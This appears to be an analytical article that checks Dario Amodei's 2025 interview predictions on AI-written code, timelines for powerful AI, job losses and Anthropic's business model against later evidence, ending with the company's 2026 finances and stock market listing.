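In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that Claude wrote, or helped to write, most of Anthropic's code. That March, he had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some other places. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that the share was only 20% to 40% in most other businesses.

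Anthropic's own figure is a little awkward for Amodei because it doesn't confirm that the company had passed 90% months earlier. Anthropic said that, as of May 2026, Claude had written "more than 80%" of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That could still mean 90%, and the share would be higher if it counted throwaway scripts.

The share is also a poor measure of productivity, and Amodei himself called it "a very weak criterion". Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company said this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the typical answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought this estimate was also somewhat too high.

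Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, an outside group, has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, a doubling is far more than the 15% to 20% that Amodei had estimated in February, though the two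 figures don't measure quite the same thing.

### The date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had defined the term in "Machines of Loving Grace" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone for hours, days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

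In late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, reasoned that powerful AI should be able to automate nearly all AI research, and that existing trends pointed to a later date. METR's trend, for example, implied a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood thought that for Anthropic to be on course, by September 2026 AI would need to complete engineering tasks that take people many months, and by December it would need to do virtually all research engineering. It proposed counting the prediction as false if AI clearly could not do this kind of work by the start of July 2027.

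AI had reached 16 hours by June 2026, about half a year ahead of the trend Redwood used but still far short of many months. Models already meet part of the definition, since they can work alone on tasks that would take a person days. But METR's results on judgement suggest that they can't yet run AI research without people.

Some forecasters expect that to change soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved towards shorter timelines, but thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Amodei's date has moved slightly later. In mid-2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027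 at the earliest. Early 2027 now looks too soon, though by much less than most people would have guessed when Anthropic predicted it.

### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Kantrowitz brought up the jobs forecast in his first question, but Amodei barely argued for it in the interview. He said he had a duty to warn people, and that his warnings were often extrapolations "where no one can be sure".

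When Amodei made the forecast to Axios in May 2025, he gave a range of one to five years and said that unemployment could rise to 10–20%. US unemployment was then a little over 4%. He imagined a future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year, but a fifth of people have no job. He suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which the government would redistribute.

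The forecast depends on AI becoming capable enough to do the work and on employers adopting it quickly. Amodei is much more confident about the first. He told Patel that large companies adopt even an easy tool like Claude Code many months later than start-ups do, because they have to satisfy their lawyers, meet security rules and train thousands of staff. He also said that AI might first write 90% of the code, then do 90% of a software engineer's whole job, and finally reduce demand for engineers by 90%. He expects all of this to happen, but called the first and last stages "worlds apart".

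In January 2026 Amodei repeated the forecast with the same range of one to five years. According to Kahn, he expected AI to be as capable as all humans within two years, but to displace only half of entry-level workers within five because adoption would be slow.

METR's results can't settle this. Its chart covers programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, which cover a broader range of work.

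### What has happened to young workers

The clearest sign of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used payroll records for millions of American workers and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after adjusting for company-wide problems. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than help with it.

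Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job adverts from about 285,000 American companies. At companies that had adopted AI, junior employment fell relative to other companies, while senior employment kept growing. The junior decline came mainly from slower hiring, with few extra layoffs.

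Other researchers found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than in earlier periods of new technology. In March 2026, Anthropic's own economists reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and only tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

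These results conflict less than they seem to. A fall in hiring of people in their early twenties barely changes national totals, and a survey of people with jobs can miss those who weren't hired. But AI may not be the main cause of the fall, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Amodei was probably right to worry about entry-level workers in particular, but a relative fall of 13% in the most exposed occupations is far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The studies don't refute his five-year forecast, though, because it runs until 2030 and they mostly cover models much weaker than today's.

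### What he would do about it

In January Amodei called for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits, and warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". He also wanted AI companies to steer their customers towards using AI for new products rather than to cut staff.

Amodei went into more detail in "Policy on the AI Exponential", where he called lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and said he had warned of it so that people could prepare. Much of the essay is about other matters, including how to regulate AI and new drugs. He wanted frontier models regulated rather like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe ones. He also wanted drug regulators to prepare for a large increase in new medicines, and to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments once the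 simulations work.

Amodei proposed three levels of help for workers. Governments should first collect better data on the jobs AI displaces. They could then slow the losses with tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for retraining, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. The choice between wage insurance and a basic income depends on the data, because wage insurance makes little sense if there are no jobs to move to, and a basic income is an expensive response to a temporary shock.

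## The break with OpenAI and Anthropic's business model

OpenAI was the first place where Amodei had the money to test the scaling laws with large models. According to Big Technology, OpenAI gave him 50–60% of its computing power to build GPT-3, a project that cost tens of millions of dollars. Kantrowitz asked why someone worried about safety would leave that position in December 2020, knowing that OpenAI would carry on without him.

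Amodei said that he and his colleagues had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly for safety, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they had helped to invent, did not work on a model as small as GPT-1. The technique uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. He concluded that nobody can work on safety and capability separately for long. In his view, whether a company is careful depends on how it decides when to release models, how to govern itself and what to tell the public. He led the development of GPT-3 but did not control those decisions.

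Amodei also did not trust OpenAI's leaders. He told Kantrowitz that if a company's leader is not honest and does not want to make the world better, "you're just contributing to something bad". He said that earlier employers had recruited people with a story about their good intentions, which he came to see as insincere. He didn't name any of OpenAI's leaders or describe a decision he thought dishonest, so the accusation is hard to check.

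Some of his colleagues suspected a bid for control instead. According to Big Technology, some also found his long memos heavy-handed, and he could be abrasive about projects he didn't believe in. Jack Clark, who left with him, said the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views. Both accounts could be true, since someone who thinks safety depends on who runs a company would want a say in running it, and opponents could see that as a grab for power.

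OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company's focus on making AI safe and widely available hadn't changed, but did not directly answer the charge of insincerity. The spokesperson's other point, that Anthropic had come to behave much like OpenAI, has more substance. By July 2025 Anthropic depended on Amazon and Google for much of its money, and Amodei was arguing inside the company for taking investment from Gulf states. He wrote to staff that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

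At Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founders have kept the control he lacked at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a structure in which the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

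### Selling to businesses

OpenAI built its business around consumer use of ChatGPT, while Anthropic focused on companies, developers and heavy professional users. In July 2025, most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, which lets other companies use Claude in their own products. Amodei expected business use of AI to become larger than consumer use, and thought serving businesses also gave Anthropic a better reason to improve its models.

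Amodei gave the example of a model that improves at biochemistry from the level of an undergraduate to that of a graduate student. Perhaps 1% of consumers would care, he said, but a drug company such as Pfizer might pay ten times as much for it. Coding also appealed to Anthropic because a model that writes better code helps the company build the next model.

The weakness of this strategy is that a company using the API can switch to a competitor's better model, whereas people return to ChatGPT out of habit. Aaron Levie, whose company Box buys from Anthropic, told Big Technology that there was a clear advantage in being six months or a year ahead. Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to keep improving its models, which makes it harder for the company to slow down alone.

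Amodei's prediction about business demand has held up well, and some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's own accounts. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports, from an interview with OpenAI's finance chief, that the company's business revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026 while its consumer revenue grew by 20%. Businesses and consumers now each bring in about half of OpenAI's sales, even though ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year by then, up from 950 a year earlier, but five customers still supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

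### Talent, capital and Meta's offers

Kantrowitz suggested that Anthropic might have "the right idea, but the wrong resources", while Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were building enormous data centres. Amodei replied that Anthropic's would be roughly as large, and that the company used its money better. He had told early investors that if Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for $1 billion, its lack of money was only "a temporary defect".

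In the interview, Amodei supported this claim with Anthropic's revenue growth, which shows that customers liked the models but not that the models were cheap to make. Better evidence came in October 2026, when Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used about $10 billion of investors' money, net, in its whole history, remarkably little for a company of its size. This doesn't prove the tenfold advantage, because customers' payments had covered much of the cost of computing.

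Amodei attributed Anthropic's advantage to its talent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been offering AI researchers huge pay packages, but Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies, and that some had refused even to speak to Zuckerberg. He told staff that Anthropic would not match the offers. The company assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate, and he thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick them.

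According to The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in a company's mission. He did not say how many employees had left. His staff also had a financial reason to stay, because Anthropic was in talks with investors that would more than double its valuation.

### Open weights

Anthropic also faced competitors that gave their models away. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, which anyone could download and run. DeepSeek charged about a fortieth of what its rivals did. On the day Nvidia's shares fell 17% in response, Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that Amodei had reassured about DeepSeek, wired Anthropic $1 billion.

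Amodei called open weights "a red herring". With ordinary open-source software, many people can read the code and improve it, but nobody can read a model's parameters in the same way. A large model is also expensive to run, even if it is free to download. Amodei said that when a new model appears, he only asks whether it is better than Anthropic's at the things that matter.

Amodei was right that a model with free weights still costs money to run, but open models still threaten Anthropic's business. A cloud company that hosts someone else's open model has no training costs to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of running it. Anthropic can charge more only while its own models are clearly better. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about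 $600 million in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan thought cheaper competitors might be the cause. One of them was OpenAI, whose best models are closed, so open models were at most part of the cause.

### Profitable models, unprofitable company

Kantrowitz asked when Anthropic would make a profit, since it was on course to lose about $3 billion that year. Amodei answered with a thought experiment and stressed that the numbers were not Anthropic's. In it, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023. The model earns $200 million in 2024, while the company spends $1 billion on its successor. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on the next one.

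| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Profit on that model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's losses grow tenfold because each new model costs ten times as much as the last. More generally, if each model earns r times its training cost and each new model costs g times as much as the last, the company's profit or loss in any year is (r − g) times the cost of the previous model. The models are profitable if r is more than 1, but the company loses money as long as r is less than g.

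This is a sound explanation of how a good business can report large losses. It doesn't show that Anthropic was a good business, because Amodei assumed that each model would earn twice its training cost. He also left out the cost of inference, which means running a model for customers. If inference uses up half the revenue, a model that earns twice its training cost only breaks even.

Amodei said separately that running the models was "already fairly profitable". R&D World cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 38% to more than 70% by May 2026. The models in his example would lose money at a 38% margin, but at 70% each would make a profit of 40% on its training cost.

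The newest model is the largest risk. When training costs rise tenfold with each model, the newest one accounts for about 90% of everything the company has spent on training. In the example, the first two models make a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the $10 billion model then brings in no revenue, the company has lost $8.9 billion overall.

Amodei admitted that models could stop improving. If they did, he said, a company might have spent a lot on one "boondoggle", but the industry would be left with the profits from its existing models. Kantrowitz objected that open models could catch up with a company that stopped investing. Those profits would then shrink too. Amodei replied that open weights were a red herring, but this didn't explain why customers would keep paying for a model that had lost its lead.

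### Complaints about prices

Kieran Klaassen, a developer, told Big Technology that in one month he had used $6,000 worth of Claude at API prices on a $200 subscription. Amodei said that Anthropic hadn't fully understood how much people could use and had just tightened the limits. He added, "We are not, in fact losing money."

That is hard to believe of Klaassen's subscription, since Anthropic would have broken even on it only if running the models cost about 3% of the API price. Amodei's statement makes more sense as a claim about subscribers in general, most of whom presumably used far less.

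Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, complained that the price of using Anthropic's models had stopped falling. Amodei expected the price of a given level of ability to keep falling, while the best models would cost about the same and do much more. OpenAI's releases in September 2026 fit this forecast. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the coding performance of GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task, less than four weeks after Astra came out.

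### How fast revenue grew

Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to about $4.5 billion by July 2025. The last figure is annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The earlier figures appear to be annualised too, since Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives annualised revenue of $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December.

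Anthropic actually took in much less, about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and nearly $4.6 billion over the whole year. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cites a Reuters report that the full-year figure was twelve times that of 2024, which puts 2024 at a little under $400 million. Amodei's tenfold growth rate was accurate, but listeners could easily have misjudged Anthropic's size.

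Amodei was nervous about predicting another year of tenfold growth, but Anthropic had one. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. He had also said that two more years of tenfold growth would bring annual revenue "well into the hundred billions". For Anthropic to reach that by July 2027, its growth would need to speed up again. Tenfold annual growth requires about 78% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and at 47% a quarter it would grow a little less than fivefold in a year.

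It is unclear why growth slowed. Mowshowitz blamed several unpopular Claude models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expected growth to pick up. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products was close to its limit.

### Profit and loss after the interview

Kantrowitz's $3 billion figure for Anthropic's loss turned out to be far too low, at least by the measure the prospectus uses. Anthropic's operating loss was $8.06 billion in 2025, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. The 2025 loss happens to be almost exactly the one Amodei used for that year in his invented example.

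Computing and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Reuters. That figure does not separate training from inference, so it can't show whether any particular model paid for itself. Other operating expenses came to about $5.3 billion, or 42% of the total. Amodei had told Kantrowitz that staff and buildings were "actually not that large in the scheme of things". This looks doubtful, although some of the $5.3 billion was probably share-based pay.

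Results improved sharply in 2026. The adjusted margin in this table leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 because its revenue had grown faster than its computing costs. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025, and $2.08 by that second quarter. This was better than Amodei's example, in which the company never makes a profit while it is still training larger models.

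Anthropic ran short of computing power in the third quarter and had to rent more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of this expensive capacity and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

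Headlines reported much larger losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. The notes became worth more as its valuation rose, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over those six months.

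### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 2.6 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's was $17 billion, but the two companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

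Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the difference matters, but it is unlikely to change the order. Anthropic's revenue would fall to $10 billion only if its partners kept more than four-fifths of the money from those sales.

The gap in profitability is wider. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, also excluding pay in shares. OpenAI serves far more free users, which may explain some of the gap, and Amodei's choice to focus on paying businesses looks like a good one.

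### The listing and the bills to come

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. The shares sold at $83 and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97.

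Reports differ on what that closing price made the company worth. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion, while Constantin's figure for the opening implies about $1.75 trillion at the close. The difference may come from counting different classes of shares. Even the lower figure is more than twenty times Anthropic's $61 billion valuation when Amodei spoke to Kantrowitz. OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

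Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of an earlier list of contracts worth $630 billion. Under its agreement with Google, if Anthropic's actual spending falls short, it "must pay Google the difference."

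These contracts should replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper capacity, and Anthropic needs them if demand keeps growing. But they make it much more costly if its models stop improving than in Amodei's 2025 example, where a company wrote off one training run and kept earning revenue from its existing models. Anthropic would have to keep paying for data centres it had ordered for a much larger business. Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.
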